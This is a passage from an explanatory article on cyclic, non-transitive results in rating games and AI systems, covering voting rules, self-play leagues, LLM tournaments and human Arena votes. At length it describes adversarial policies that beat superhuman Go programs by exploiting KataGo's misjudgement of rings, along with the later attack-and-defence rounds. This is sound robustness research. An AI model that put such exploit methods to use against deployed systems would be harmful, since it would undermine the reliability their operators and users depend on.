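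The main advantage of α-rank is that it can handle games with many players or with different roles, where finding a Nash equilibrium can be impractical. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes an open-source library for research on games, gives this as a practical reason to use α-rank. The method can also spread weight more evenly across tasks. On the eight-agent Atari data, Lanctot and colleagues found that it gave every game some weight, from 0.5% to 5.7%.

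### What election rules do with a cycle

Treating tasks or matches as voters, Lanctot and colleagues apply nine election rules. Voting needs only an order within each task, so nobody has to put a racing time and a puzzle score on the same scale. Six of the rules can work from pairwise results alone. Applied to the running example, they give:

| Rule | What it uses | Running example | With a copy of C |
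|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | total share of votes won | A, B, C | B, A, both Cs |
| Copeland | number of opponents beaten | three-way tie | B, both Cs, A |
| Kemeny–Young | the order that agrees with the most votes | A, B, C | B, both Cs, A |
| Ranked pairs | the largest wins first, skipping any that would complete a cycle | A, B, C | A, B, both Cs |
| Schulze | chains of wins, each as strong as its weakest win | A, B, C | A, B, both Cs |
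| Maximal lotteries | the mix that no player beats on average | A 38%, B 23%, C 38% | A 38%, B 23%, both Cs 38% in total |

Kemeny–Young, ranked pairs and Schulze all break the cycle by overriding its narrowest win, C's win over A. They put A first and C last, so the order no longer shows that A usually loses to C. Adding copies can't change the order under ranked pairs or Schulze, but under Kemeny–Young a single copy of C moves A from first to last.

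Maximal lotteries closely resemble Nash averaging, but they use vote margins instead of log-odds and report the weights themselves. Margins stay finite even for an undefeated record, and the resulting mix wins at least half its matches against every opponent. The Nash averaging mix wins only 48% of its matches against C, because average log-odds of zero don't guarantee a 50% win rate.

Maximal lotteries also have the strongest theoretical support. If the same mix is best for two separate groups of voters, it is also best for the combined group. No rule that always names a definite winner can guarantee this and also always choose the player who beats everyone else when there is one. Brandl and Brandt (2026) show in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that only maximal lotteries satisfy both this consistency across groups and a strong form of clone invariance. Earlier work had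 proved this only for an idealised model without individual voters.

The same data can produce very different rankings under different voting rules. When Lanctot and colleagues added the human baseline to the Atari results, it came first under plurality voting, which counts first places, because it had the top score on 19 of the 54 games. Rainbow, the next best, had 11. But the human did poorly on many other games, and it came sixth under Borda and seventh under Copeland, Kemeny–Young, ranked pairs, Schulze and a repeated version of maximal lotteries. The rules that ranked it seventh compare agents pair by pair, and six AI agents each beat the human on more games than they lost.

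Some voting rules also predict results well. Lanctot and colleagues used about 28,000 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation, to predict the finishing order in 3,000 others. They repeated this with 50 random splits of the data. The Copeland rule had the lowest error and beat Elo, while the Borda rule did worse than Elo.

### Small errors that change the answer

Suppose C beats A 51% of the time instead of 73%, with the other two results unchanged. The Nash weights are then about 0.495 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.495 for C, and all three players still have a rating of 0. If C's win rate drops to 49%, A is favoured against both other players and gets all the weight. B's rating falls from 0 to −2, or about 350 Elo points, although B's own results are unchanged. By the earlier sample-size formula, it takes about 20,000 games to tell a 51% win rate from an even match.

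With a large α, the same change moves α-rank from one-third for each player to 100% for A, and it turns Copeland's three-way tie into a clear order. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny–Young give A, B, C both before and after the change. But if all three wins in a cycle are about the same size, chance decides which is the narrowest, and so which player these three methods rank first.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove a weaker kind of stability. If no log-odds in the table are wrong by more than ε, then no opponent can gain more than ε on average against the calculated mix. The mix is therefore still good to play, even though its weights are a poor guide to which players matter.

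Clone invariance has a similar limit, because real copies rarely get exactly equal results. If C's copy wins 51% of its games against C and the two do equally well against A and B, the copy gets the whole weight of 0.4 and C gets none. The ratings barely change here, with C's falling to −0.016 and the others staying at 0. But anyone who reads the weights as a list of important players would wrongly drop C.

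The sensible response is to report how uncertain the ranking is, as Rowland and colleagues do for α-rank. Their scheduler keeps running games for comparisons where it is still unclear which result is higher, and they then calculate the range of scores that the remaining uncertainty allows. The number of games needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest gap between compared results. If two results are exactly equal, no such scheduler is guaranteed to finish.

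### Applications to language models

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, applied maximal lotteries to 37,109 votes that LMArena collected on 23 models between April and July 2025. They grouped the votes by the language of the prompt (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese).

On the pooled votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro received all the weight. This can only happen if a model beats or ties every other model, so there was no cycle at the top of the table. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did noticeably worse with some languages than with others, so Khalaf and colleagues calculated a "robust lottery", the mix of models with the highest win rate under the least favourable blend of languages. That mix contained Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

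They then tested both mixes on the 20% of votes they had held out. The robust mix had a higher win rate in its worst language than the ordinary maximal lottery had in its own, and a slightly lower one in its best. The robust mix's overall win rate was about 2 percentage points lower on the held-out votes than on the votes used to fit it, while the ordinary lottery's was about 6 points lower.

The held-out test is more convincing than the differences between individual models. The data average about 147 votes per pair of models, but only about 10 per pair in Chinese. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Opus 4 in Chinese (5 votes), Polish (17) and Russian (10), but lost in English (54). Chance could easily produce reversals like this, and may also have influenced which four models ended up in the mix.

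Other researchers treat prompts or tasks as competitors too. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets up a game in which two players each pick a model and a third picks a task. The third player scores more when the task separates the two models, so it has no reason to choose a task that all models fail equally. Three-player games can have many Nash equilibria that give different ratings, so the paper uses a broader kind of equilibrium in which the players can coordinate their choices. A model's rating is how much a player would lose by always picking that model instead of following the equilibrium.

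On 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, the method tied four models for first place, each with a different strength. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood out at generating code, for example, and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising. The other two were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Elo and the plain average gave all four separate ranks. The tie is more informative here because the method also shows how much each task contributed to each rating.

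Liu and colleagues used a similar three-sided game and repeated their simulation of developers who chase the highest rating, with equilibrium ratings in place of Elo. The simulated models kept improving at a range of skills instead of specialising in the most common one.

### Equilibrium weights and vector ratings

Vector ratings don't determine how much each matchup should count in a ranking. Nash averaging does, and it rates all three players in the running example at 0, so none is best overall. But these ratings, and the weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, would be the same if every result were reversed, so unlike a vector rating, they can't show that C should not be matched against A.

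The equilibrium mix is also of limited use to someone who must deploy a single system. Its guarantee holds only if opponents don't know which player they will face. An opponent who knows that A is in use can choose C.

Unlike vector ratings, equilibrium methods also need a result for every pair of players. Khalaf and colleagues count a pair with no votes as an even match, which could create or remove a cycle. Testers could instead fill the gaps with a vector rating's predictions before calculating the equilibrium. They would need to check how the weights change across the plausible range of each prediction, because predicting the wrong favourite in one pair can move all the weight to a single player.

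## Cycles among game-playing agents

Games provide most of the evidence on how often real players form cycles, because programs can play each other thousands of times. Cycles also affect how developers train these programs. The usual method is self-play, in which an agent learns by playing copies of itself.

### Self-play and AlphaStar's league

In the simplest kind of self-play, each new version of an agent trains to beat the previous one. Without cycles, each version would also beat all the earlier ones. But in the running example, B beats C, A beats B and C beats A, so an agent that starts out playing like C could learn to play like B, then A, and then C again.

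If the developers rate each version only by its matches against the one before, the rating rises by 347 Elo points, then another 347, then 174. After one full cycle, the rating is about 870 points higher, although the agent plays exactly as it did at the start.

Rating all the versions in one pool would expose this, because the first and last would get the same rating. But a rising rating in a pool can still hide a growing weakness. Suppose an agent wins 80% of its games against each of ten older versions, and its successor wins 95% against nine of them and 20% against the tenth. The successor gets a higher rating because it wins 87.5% on average, but its worst result is 20%, compared with 80% for the earlier agent.

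DeepMind had to deal with cycles in AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019. StarCraft strategies can counter one another in a loop: roughly, an early attack beats all-out economic growth, growth beats a cautious defence, and a cautious defence beats the early attack. Bertrand and colleagues quote AlphaStar's developers as saying that self-play "is more forgetful" in this game. To avoid cycles, the developers kept a "league" of saved versions and trained new agents against all of them.

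Old versions cover only the strategies that training has already produced, so the league also included exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. An exploiter might lose to most of the league and have a low rating, but if it reliably beats the best agent, the best agent needs to practise against it more than against any other opponent.

### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues at DeepMind later proposed a general account of where cycles occur. They argue that the games people enjoy reward practice but also allow many styles of play, which can counter one another. They expect cycles to be common at middling skill and rare among the best players, where general skill decides most games. Cycles should also be rare among the very worst players, because few strategies lose to everything. A plot with skill as its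 height and the amount of cycling as its width looks like a spinning top.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" includes a proof that long cycles must exist. Two players can use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, then follow a prearranged table that determines which of them loses on purpose. Any pattern of wins and losses is possible as long as the players can exchange enough information before the result is settled. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such identities, so it contains a cycle of 47 strategies. Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000. Nobody would play these strategies in earnest, so the proof is little guide to how agents behave when they are trying to win.

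Czarnecki and colleagues ran experiments on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of them, they built about 1,000 agents from standard search programs by varying how far ahead each one searched and the random numbers it used. They also included agents that tried to lose. The StarCraft agents came from AlphaStar's training.

They then measured cycling with Nash clustering, which finds the equilibrium mix described in the previous section, removes every agent with weight in it, and repeats the calculation on the rest. The agents removed in each round form one cluster. If the agents have a strict order, every cluster contains a single agent, whereas the three players in the running example form one cluster. In all nine games, the largest clusters were at middling skill and the clusters near the top were small. But in Blotto, a game that people study more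 than they play, the clusters kept growing as skill increased.

Cluster size is a rough measure. Like the cyclic share, it doesn't show how strong a cycle is, and it depends on how many different agents the researchers built at each level. In most of the games, the best agents were the same few programs running long searches, which may have made them more alike than strong players need to be.

Cycles should disappear close to perfect play, because a player who never loses can't be part of one. Search programs can come close to perfection in tic-tac-toe or in Go on a 3×3 board, which was one of the versions tested. But an agent can be far better than any human and still be far from perfect. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that people found exploits against OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 system. Superhuman Go programs have also lost to much weaker opponents, as the next section describes. The spinning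 top is therefore a poor reason to assume that a top-rated system has no such weakness.

The same paper tested how many opponents an agent needs in training. Each run started with a group of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with an agent that beat the group on average. If several agents qualified, the researchers chose the weakest, to imitate training that finds the easiest way to win. Small groups cycled in every real game. Once the group passed a critical size, which differed between games, training nearly always reached the strongest agent. No group was large enough in an artificial game that was purely cyclic, while a single opponent was enough in an artificial game without cycles.

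No agent in a Nash cluster, or in any weaker cluster, can beat that cluster's equilibrium mix on average. A newcomer that beats every member of a cluster must therefore belong to a stronger one. This doesn't follow if even one member is missing from the group it beats, because the newcomer might lose to that member. In a large game, developers can't check whether the group is complete, because they don't know all the styles that exist.

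### Human chess and StarCraft

Search programs may not play like people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in more than a billion human games from the chess websites Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. Nash clusters were largest, and cycles of three most numerous, at ratings between 1300 and 1700. The researchers suggest that many people get stuck at that level partly because they have to learn to answer many different styles.

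However, the "players" in this analysis are groups of people with similar ratings. In a cycle, for example, people rated about 1510 beat people rated about 1500, who beat people rated about 1490, who beat the first group. Each group mixes many styles, so real cycles between styles would mostly average out.

Chance, however, could easily produce cycles between such groups. The method counts any average score above even as a win. Under Elo, the stronger of two groups ten points apart has an expected score of 51.4%, and by the earlier sample-size formula it takes about 9,500 games to tell that from an even match. The researchers sampled 120,000 Lichess games a month, or 1.44 million a year. If the groups were ten points wide and half of the year's games were between players rated 1300 to 1700, each pair of groups in that range would have about 900 games, far too few to show reliably which of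 two neighbouring groups is stronger.

When two groups had not played each other, the researchers used Elo's prediction, which can't produce a cycle. Missing matchups are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players. The method could therefore find most cycles at middle ratings even if Elo described chess perfectly, and the peak coincided with the most common ratings. Simulating the same schedule with results drawn from Elo would show how much of the peak comes from the method. *JiangJun* (2023), which also uses Nash clustering, reports a similar shape in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

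Bertrand and colleagues reached a different conclusion by comparing individual players. They fitted their disc rating to 4.7 million Lichess games between players rated above 2200 and to 1.7 million games from StarCraft II tournaments. To reduce noise, they kept only pairs who had played each other many times. With more than 80 games per pair, the chess players formed a complete ranking. StarCraft also looked mainly transitive, but less so than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair.

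This doesn't rule out cycles, because a single disc can miss a cycle among a few players. The chess data also leave out the mid-level players, among whom Czarnecki and colleagues expect most cycles. The two views are compatible, because differences in skill can explain most results across a wide pool even if players of similar skill beat one another in cycles.

### Language models at board games

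Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Who is a Better Player*, ran one of the few tournaments for language models that looked explicitly for cycles. In August 2025, they reported results for 20 models in five games. Four were tic-tac-toe, Gomoku (five in a row), Reversi and chess. In the fifth, called Free-Style, the two models first negotiated the rules. Every pair played each game three times. The researchers drew an arrow from the winner of each best-of-three match to the loser and searched for loops:

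| Game | Loops found | Models in the longest loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | 93 | 17 |
| Free-Style | 93 | 19 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 79 | 19 |
| Reversi | 79 | 17 |
| Chess | 8 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues take the loops as a sign that a model's ability doesn't carry over from one opponent to another. But three games say little about which of two models is better, so many of these loops could be due to luck. Suppose the 20 models had a perfect order, with no draws, and the better model always had the same chance of winning a game. Best-of-three matches would still produce many cycles of three, all of them false:

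| Better model's chance in one game | In best of three | False cycles of three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (all equal) | 50% | 285 |
| 60% | 65% | 260 |
| 75% | 84% | 150 |
| 90% | 97% | 31 |

The long loops aren't good evidence of intransitivity either. Even if the 20 models had a perfect order of strength, with the better model winning 75% of single games, a loop through all 20 would appear about nine times in ten. We would therefore expect loops of 17 or 19 models from luck alone.

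The published loop counts can't be compared directly with the second table, because they seem to include only some of the loops. Gomoku had almost no draws, and if every pair has a winner, a loop of 17 models implies at least 120 loops in total. A higher count also doesn't mean the results are less well ordered. Gomoku ties for the most loops, but it had the widest spread of records, from an average of 1 win in 19 games to an average of 17 wins.

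Chess is an exception mainly because most games were drawn. A cycle of three models needs a winner in each of its three pairings, and a draw has no winner. Coin flips would produce about 285 cycles of three if every pair had a winner, but only about 18 if 40% of pairs did. The low count therefore doesn't show that the models were more transitive at chess.

These models also made basic mistakes. In one game of tic-tac-toe, Gemini 2.0 Flash missed an immediate win and then lost. Two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so every loss involves a blunder. Some models may blunder more against certain opponents, which could cause real cycles, but showing this would take far more than three games per pair. Playing three games also means that one model in each pair moves first more often, and moving first is a large advantage in Gomoku.

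### Larger tournaments in 2026

Apart from the DeepMind and Kaggle tournament discussed in a later section, at least two 2026 tournaments have published their individual matches. Both give each model a single rating, and neither reports a test for cycles.

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) had 18 models challenge each other with puzzles. Each puzzle is a short program, and the solver must find an input that makes it return "true". The model that wrote the puzzle wins the round if its own solution works and the opponent fails, and loses if its own solution is wrong. Every pair of models played six duels of 14 rounds, 918 duels in total.

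The duels test both writing and solving puzzles, and some models were much better at one than the other. GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort ranked fifth at solving puzzles but 14th overall, because it gave wrong solutions to two-thirds of its own puzzles. This unevenness doesn't create a cycle, since a wrong solution loses the round against any opponent. A cycle could arise if models wrote puzzles on topics that only certain opponents found difficult, which is plausible because the models' most common topics differed widely. For example, GPT-5.5 often wrote puzzles about cryptography, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often wrote about number theory.

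Some results suggest that such effects are small. Models were no better at solving puzzles from their own developer's other models than at solving the rest. Henniger and Poesia also gave the puzzles to three separate solvers, and the models whose puzzles were hardest for these solvers were almost exactly those whose puzzles were hardest in the duels. But that comparison averages over all of a model's opponents, so it could miss a cycle for the same reason win totals do.

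Three repetitions of the whole tournament gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations of about 0.95. Luck is therefore not the main source of the ranking, but there could still be cycles, since real ones would also repeat. A simple test would be to find the cycles in one repetition and check whether they appear in the other two. Six duels are too few to judge most pairs separately, because only winning all six would be significant, so a test of all 153 pairs together would be more informative.

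*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes 999 games based on the television show *Survivor*, played by 49 models in total. In each game, seven models talk in private, make speeches and vote each other out, and the eliminated players choose the winner from the last two. Murphy assumes that a model's chance of winning is its share of the players' total skill, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two players.

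Murphy found that this assumption doesn't quite hold. When the two finalists came from different developers, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer. The preference was strongest for OpenAI models, at 15.7 points, but too small to distinguish from zero for Anthropic models. A model's chance of winning therefore depends on which other models are playing, and Murphy acknowledges that the ratings leave out this effect.

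A preference like this doesn't have to produce a cycle, but it can distort ratings much as adding copies of a player does. OpenAI models took the top three places, and some of their lead may come from the number of other OpenAI models in the pool. Looking for cycles among individual models would take many more games, because an average pair appeared together in only about 18, and one or the other won about five of those.

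## Superhuman Go programs that lose to players amateurs can beat

KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than human professionals, loses almost every game to a program trained specifically to beat it. That program loses to ordinary amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. Unlike the cycles in the language-model tournaments, this one is too lopsided to be explained by luck.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) describe how they trained this opponent, which they call an adversary. They chose KataGo as the target because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Under the spinning-top theory, cycles should be rare at its level.

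### Training against a fixed opponent

KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out continuations before each move. More search makes it stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 128 search steps per move and more than 600 Elo points above the best human at 512. They got these figures by adding up rating gaps along a chain of Go programs, so the estimate itself assumes that such gaps can be added. But the chain starts from ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

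The adversary played fixed copies of KataGo, which didn't learn from their losses as an opponent in self-play would. During its search, the adversary ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Anyone who can run KataGo can do this without seeing the numbers inside the network. The adversary started by playing at random against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search further.

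Their first adversary found a trick with passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of its games. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a rematch. But when they repeated the training against the patched program, they got a second adversary that doesn't need KataGo to pass. It also beats the unpatched program:

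| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 search steps per move throughout. With ten million steps, KataGo takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the 72% could be off by about 13 points either way. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and an earlier version trained with under 8% won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 steps.

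### The blunder

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary's attack relies on KataGo misjudging groups that form a ring.

An expert player on the team analysed a typical game. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The adversary then placed a small group of stones that looked lost, and KataGo surrounded it with a ring of its own stones. Over more than 100 moves, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere, and after move 189 it could no longer save the ring. In games like this, KataGo's network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often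 until one move before the capture.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network estimates a group's safety by passing a count of nearby empty points from stone to stone. In a ring, the count returns to where it started, so the network counts the same points several times and rates the group as very safe. In a 2023 comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he was more than 70% confident in an explanation of this general kind. The simple method works in over 99.9% of cases, so training does little to push the network towards a better one. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they changed a single stone to break a ring. This barely affected the state of the game but dramatically changed the evaluations of many KataGo versions.

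People can use the same attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public Go server, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have used the attack against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt, which is not open to the public.

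The trained adversary transferred less well. Without further training, it won 6% of its games against Leela Zero, another strong program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

### A weakness or a stronger player

An adversary could beat KataGo by exploiting a weakness or by being better at Go. To distinguish these, Wang and colleagues looked for a third player who loses to KataGo but beats the adversary. They treat this non-transitivity as the sign of a weakness, because no such player should exist if the adversary were simply stronger than KataGo.

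Amateurs can beat the adversary that defeats KataGo. A novice on the team beat it, and in more than 2,300 games over a month on a public server, it reached a rank of around 17 kyu, which is a novice's rank. The adversary was somewhat disadvantaged in these games because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. The researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the attack often fails even against other versions of KataGo.

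Suppose KataGo always beats a certain amateur, the amateur beats the adversary 99% of the time, and the adversary beats KataGo 97% of the time. These probabilities add up to 2.96, far above the limit of 2 given earlier, so the result must depend on who is playing whom, and in this case the games show how.

### What a rating shows

If these three players meet equally often, KataGo averages 1.03 wins per round, the amateur 0.99 and the adversary 0.98. A Bradley–Terry fit gives them almost the same rating:

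| | Elo rating | Predicted to beat the next player | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | +7 | 51% | 100% |
| Amateur | −2 | 50% | 99% |
| Adversary | −5 | 48% | 97% |

Someone who saw only the ratings would conclude that KataGo, which is superhuman, a hobbyist and the novice-level adversary were equally good at Go.

Real pools are larger, so a single adversary may have little effect on KataGo's rating. Suppose KataGo plays 100 equally strong programs and beats each 75% of the time, which puts it 191 Elo points above them. The adversary then joins the pool, beating KataGo 97% of the time and the others 5% of the time, which is roughly its record against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. If all pairs meet equally often, KataGo's lead over the other programs falls by only 9 points, to 182, and the adversary is rated 480 points below them. These ratings imply that KataGo will beat the adversary 98%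 of the time, but it wins only 3% of their games.

The size of the drop depends on the pool. If KataGo instead beat the 100 others 99% of the time, and the adversary beat them 1% of the time, KataGo's lead would fall by about 120 points, because losses to a very low-rated player are hard to reconcile with such a record. But KataGo would still lead by almost 700 points, and its predicted chance of beating the adversary would be close to 100%.

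### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a player's best possible opponent gains over the result of perfect play, instead of averaging over a pool of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock loses every round to paper, while someone who picks at random breaks even against everybody. If a draw counts as half a win, perfect play earns 50%, so always playing rock has an exploitability of 50 percentage points and random play has 0. Against a pool that plays all three moves equally often, the two players would have the same rating.

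Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in some small games but not in Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions. In Go, a trained adversary's win rate gives a minimum instead. If players take each colour half the time, two perfect players would each win half their games, so the adversary's 97% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 search steps is at least about 47 percentage points out of a maximum of 50. Failing to find a successful adversary would prove much less, since one might still exist.

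Exploitability alone is also a poor guide to which Go programs are safer to rely on. Any fixed program that plays imperfectly would probably lose nearly every game to an opponent that knew all its mistakes in advance. How hard those mistakes are to find and how easily the program could have avoided them matter more.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines two measures of robustness. The first is the least computing power needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games against a program. For a 50% win rate, this can't exceed the computing power needed to train the program itself, because a copy would win half its games against the original. The second is whether a person of ordinary skill, stepping in at the right moment, would reliably have avoided the loss. KataGo does badly on both, because the adversary took much less computing power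 to train than KataGo did and an amateur would have saved the ring of stones.

### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings already on the board. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved versions, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 steps, still by capturing rings. The new training also lowered its win rate against the original KataGo from 97% to 56%.

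Tseng and colleagues continued this contest and tried two other defences. This table shows the best adversary they report against each program at 4,096 steps, or with more search where they give no figure for 4,096. The last column gives the computing power used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it was built from, as a percentage of the power used to train the program. The figure for the original KataGo is 10% here because Tseng and colleagues' estimate of the computing power used to train KataGo is higher than Wang and colleagues' estimate.

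| Program attacked | Adversary's wins at 4,096 steps | Wins with more search | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 97% | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
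| New program with a transformer network | – | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

All the attacks in the table capture rings, but of different shapes. People see them as the same trick, and someone who knows how to stop one can stop the others. KataGo's training didn't generalise this way. The developers added positions from new attacks in February 2024, and by May the adversary that had previously won 65% of its games won only 3%. Tseng and colleagues then produced the adversary that won 75% with 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor) of further training, compared with about 41,500 GPU-days to train KataGo.

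They also found an attack that doesn't use rings. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently to capture one back. But the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier position, so KataGo can't recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps, which is enough for superhuman play, but its win rate dropped sharply above about 1,000 steps.

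For the nine-round defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo could beat every previous adversary in nearly all games if it used a modest amount of search. The final version still lost most games to an adversary trained against it afterwards. Two more adversaries, trained without seeing any of the intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 steps of search but only about 5% at 4,096. The defence helped, but training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

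It also lowered KataGo's rating in ordinary play, leaving the defended program about 107 Elo points weaker than the 2022 version after nine rounds. The 2022 version would rank higher on a leaderboard, even though it loses 97% of its games to an adversary that the defended program nearly always beats.

The transformer experiment tested whether the problem came from KataGo's type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, so it might struggle with a ring that covers a large part of the board. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer network from scratch, and it reached the level of a top professional, but it misjudged rings too. Without any extra training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 steps. As the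 program's rating rose during training, it also became more vulnerable to that adversary at low search. Its row in the table is weaker evidence about how much computing power an attack needs, because the program took relatively little to train, and training the full adversary took more.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported a better result from mixing the two kinds of network. On 24 of Wang and colleagues' games, the mixed network cut the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. But that test used an existing attack, and KataGo's retraining had also worked well against existing attacks. Training a new adversary against the mixed network would give a fairer comparison.

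Looking for weaknesses may also come to require less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which an agent plays badly, without having to train an opponent. Reducing the compute needed would help defenders as well as attackers, since finding new attacks was the compute-intensive part of the nine-round defence.

### Is such an opponent realistic?

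KataGo's rating is still a good guide for ordinary opponents, because almost none of them have trained a program to beat it and rings of stones are rare in normal games. The rating is less reliable when an opponent has a reason to look for a way to win. Training the original adversary took a lot of computing power, but a person could then use its attack without a computer's help, even against programs whose networks only their developers can inspect.

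Some later attacks are harder for people to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of them against the December 2023 KataGo at 512 steps, and could not make the gift attack work at 256 or 512 steps. But an attack developed for the May 2024 version worked on the December 2023 version at 4,096 steps on the third try.

Ordinary play had also failed to reveal the weakness. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it this way. More ordinary games would have made KataGo's rating more precise without exposing the weakness.

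More search also helps. In ten positions where KataGo had made its losing mistake with 1,600 search steps, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But going from 4,096 steps to ten million, about 2,400 times as many, only reduced the adversary's wins from 97% to 72%. The adversary had also learned to set its traps further ahead. When it beat KataGo at ten million steps, the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture on average, compared with six in games with less search. Wang and colleagues then tested KataGo with a billion steps on five positions from games it had lost at a million steps per move, and it chose a losing move in all five.

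FAR.AI, the research institute where several of the researchers worked, calls KataGo's defences "still incomplete" in *Beyond the Board*, its summary of the later experiments. The latest version tested was from May 2024, and newer ones may be harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, because defending against any one known attack is easy. Testing this would require training new adversaries against the finished program, since its rating would not show whether it was fully protected.

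## Human votes and AI judges comparing language models

Researchers discovered KataGo's weakness only after they trained an opponent to find it. Most comparisons of language models involve no such opponent, but the mix of prompts and judges can still produce cycles. Researchers have found a cyclic component in human votes that is probably real but very small.

### The cyclic part of Arena votes

Xing started with 57,477 Arena votes, then dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. That left 15,001 votes on 32 models, with a cyclic share of 4.2%. In bootstrap simulations where a single rating was correct, noise produced a cyclic share of 2.5% on average, and fewer than 1% of simulations reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

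After a correction for noise, the best single rating has a log loss about 0.0013 bits per vote higher than the true win probabilities. Predicting 50% every time gives a log loss of 1 bit per vote. The 0.0013-bit difference corresponds to a typical cyclic part of about 0.09 in log-odds, or 15 Elo points, by the one-eighth rule from the section on the cyclic part. That shifts the win rate in a close matchup by about 2 percentage points, whereas the rating in the running example was wrong by 33.

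Xing's test rejects additivity, but it doesn't show that any three models form a cycle. An effect this small could create one only among models that are almost equal, and Arena has many of those. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, report that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena's website in May 2026. On Elo's scale, that gap gives the first model a 57% chance of beating the fiftieth. (The paper gives 53% because it converts points to probabilities differently.) Neighbours were about one point apart on average, so a cyclic part of 15 points could easily change which one is favoured. But the favourites in such a cycle would win only 51% or 52% of the time, which hardly matters to someone choosing a model.

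Counting a tie as half a win for each side also weakens the evidence, raising the p-value to 0.06. Xing estimated the largest excess over noise for coding prompts, with a cyclic share of 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, and no excess for mathematics. Xing suggests that answers to coding prompts take more attention to judge. However, the coding result on its own could be chance (p = 0.088), and the mix of voters and prompts could also explain the cyclic part.

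### Versions of the same model

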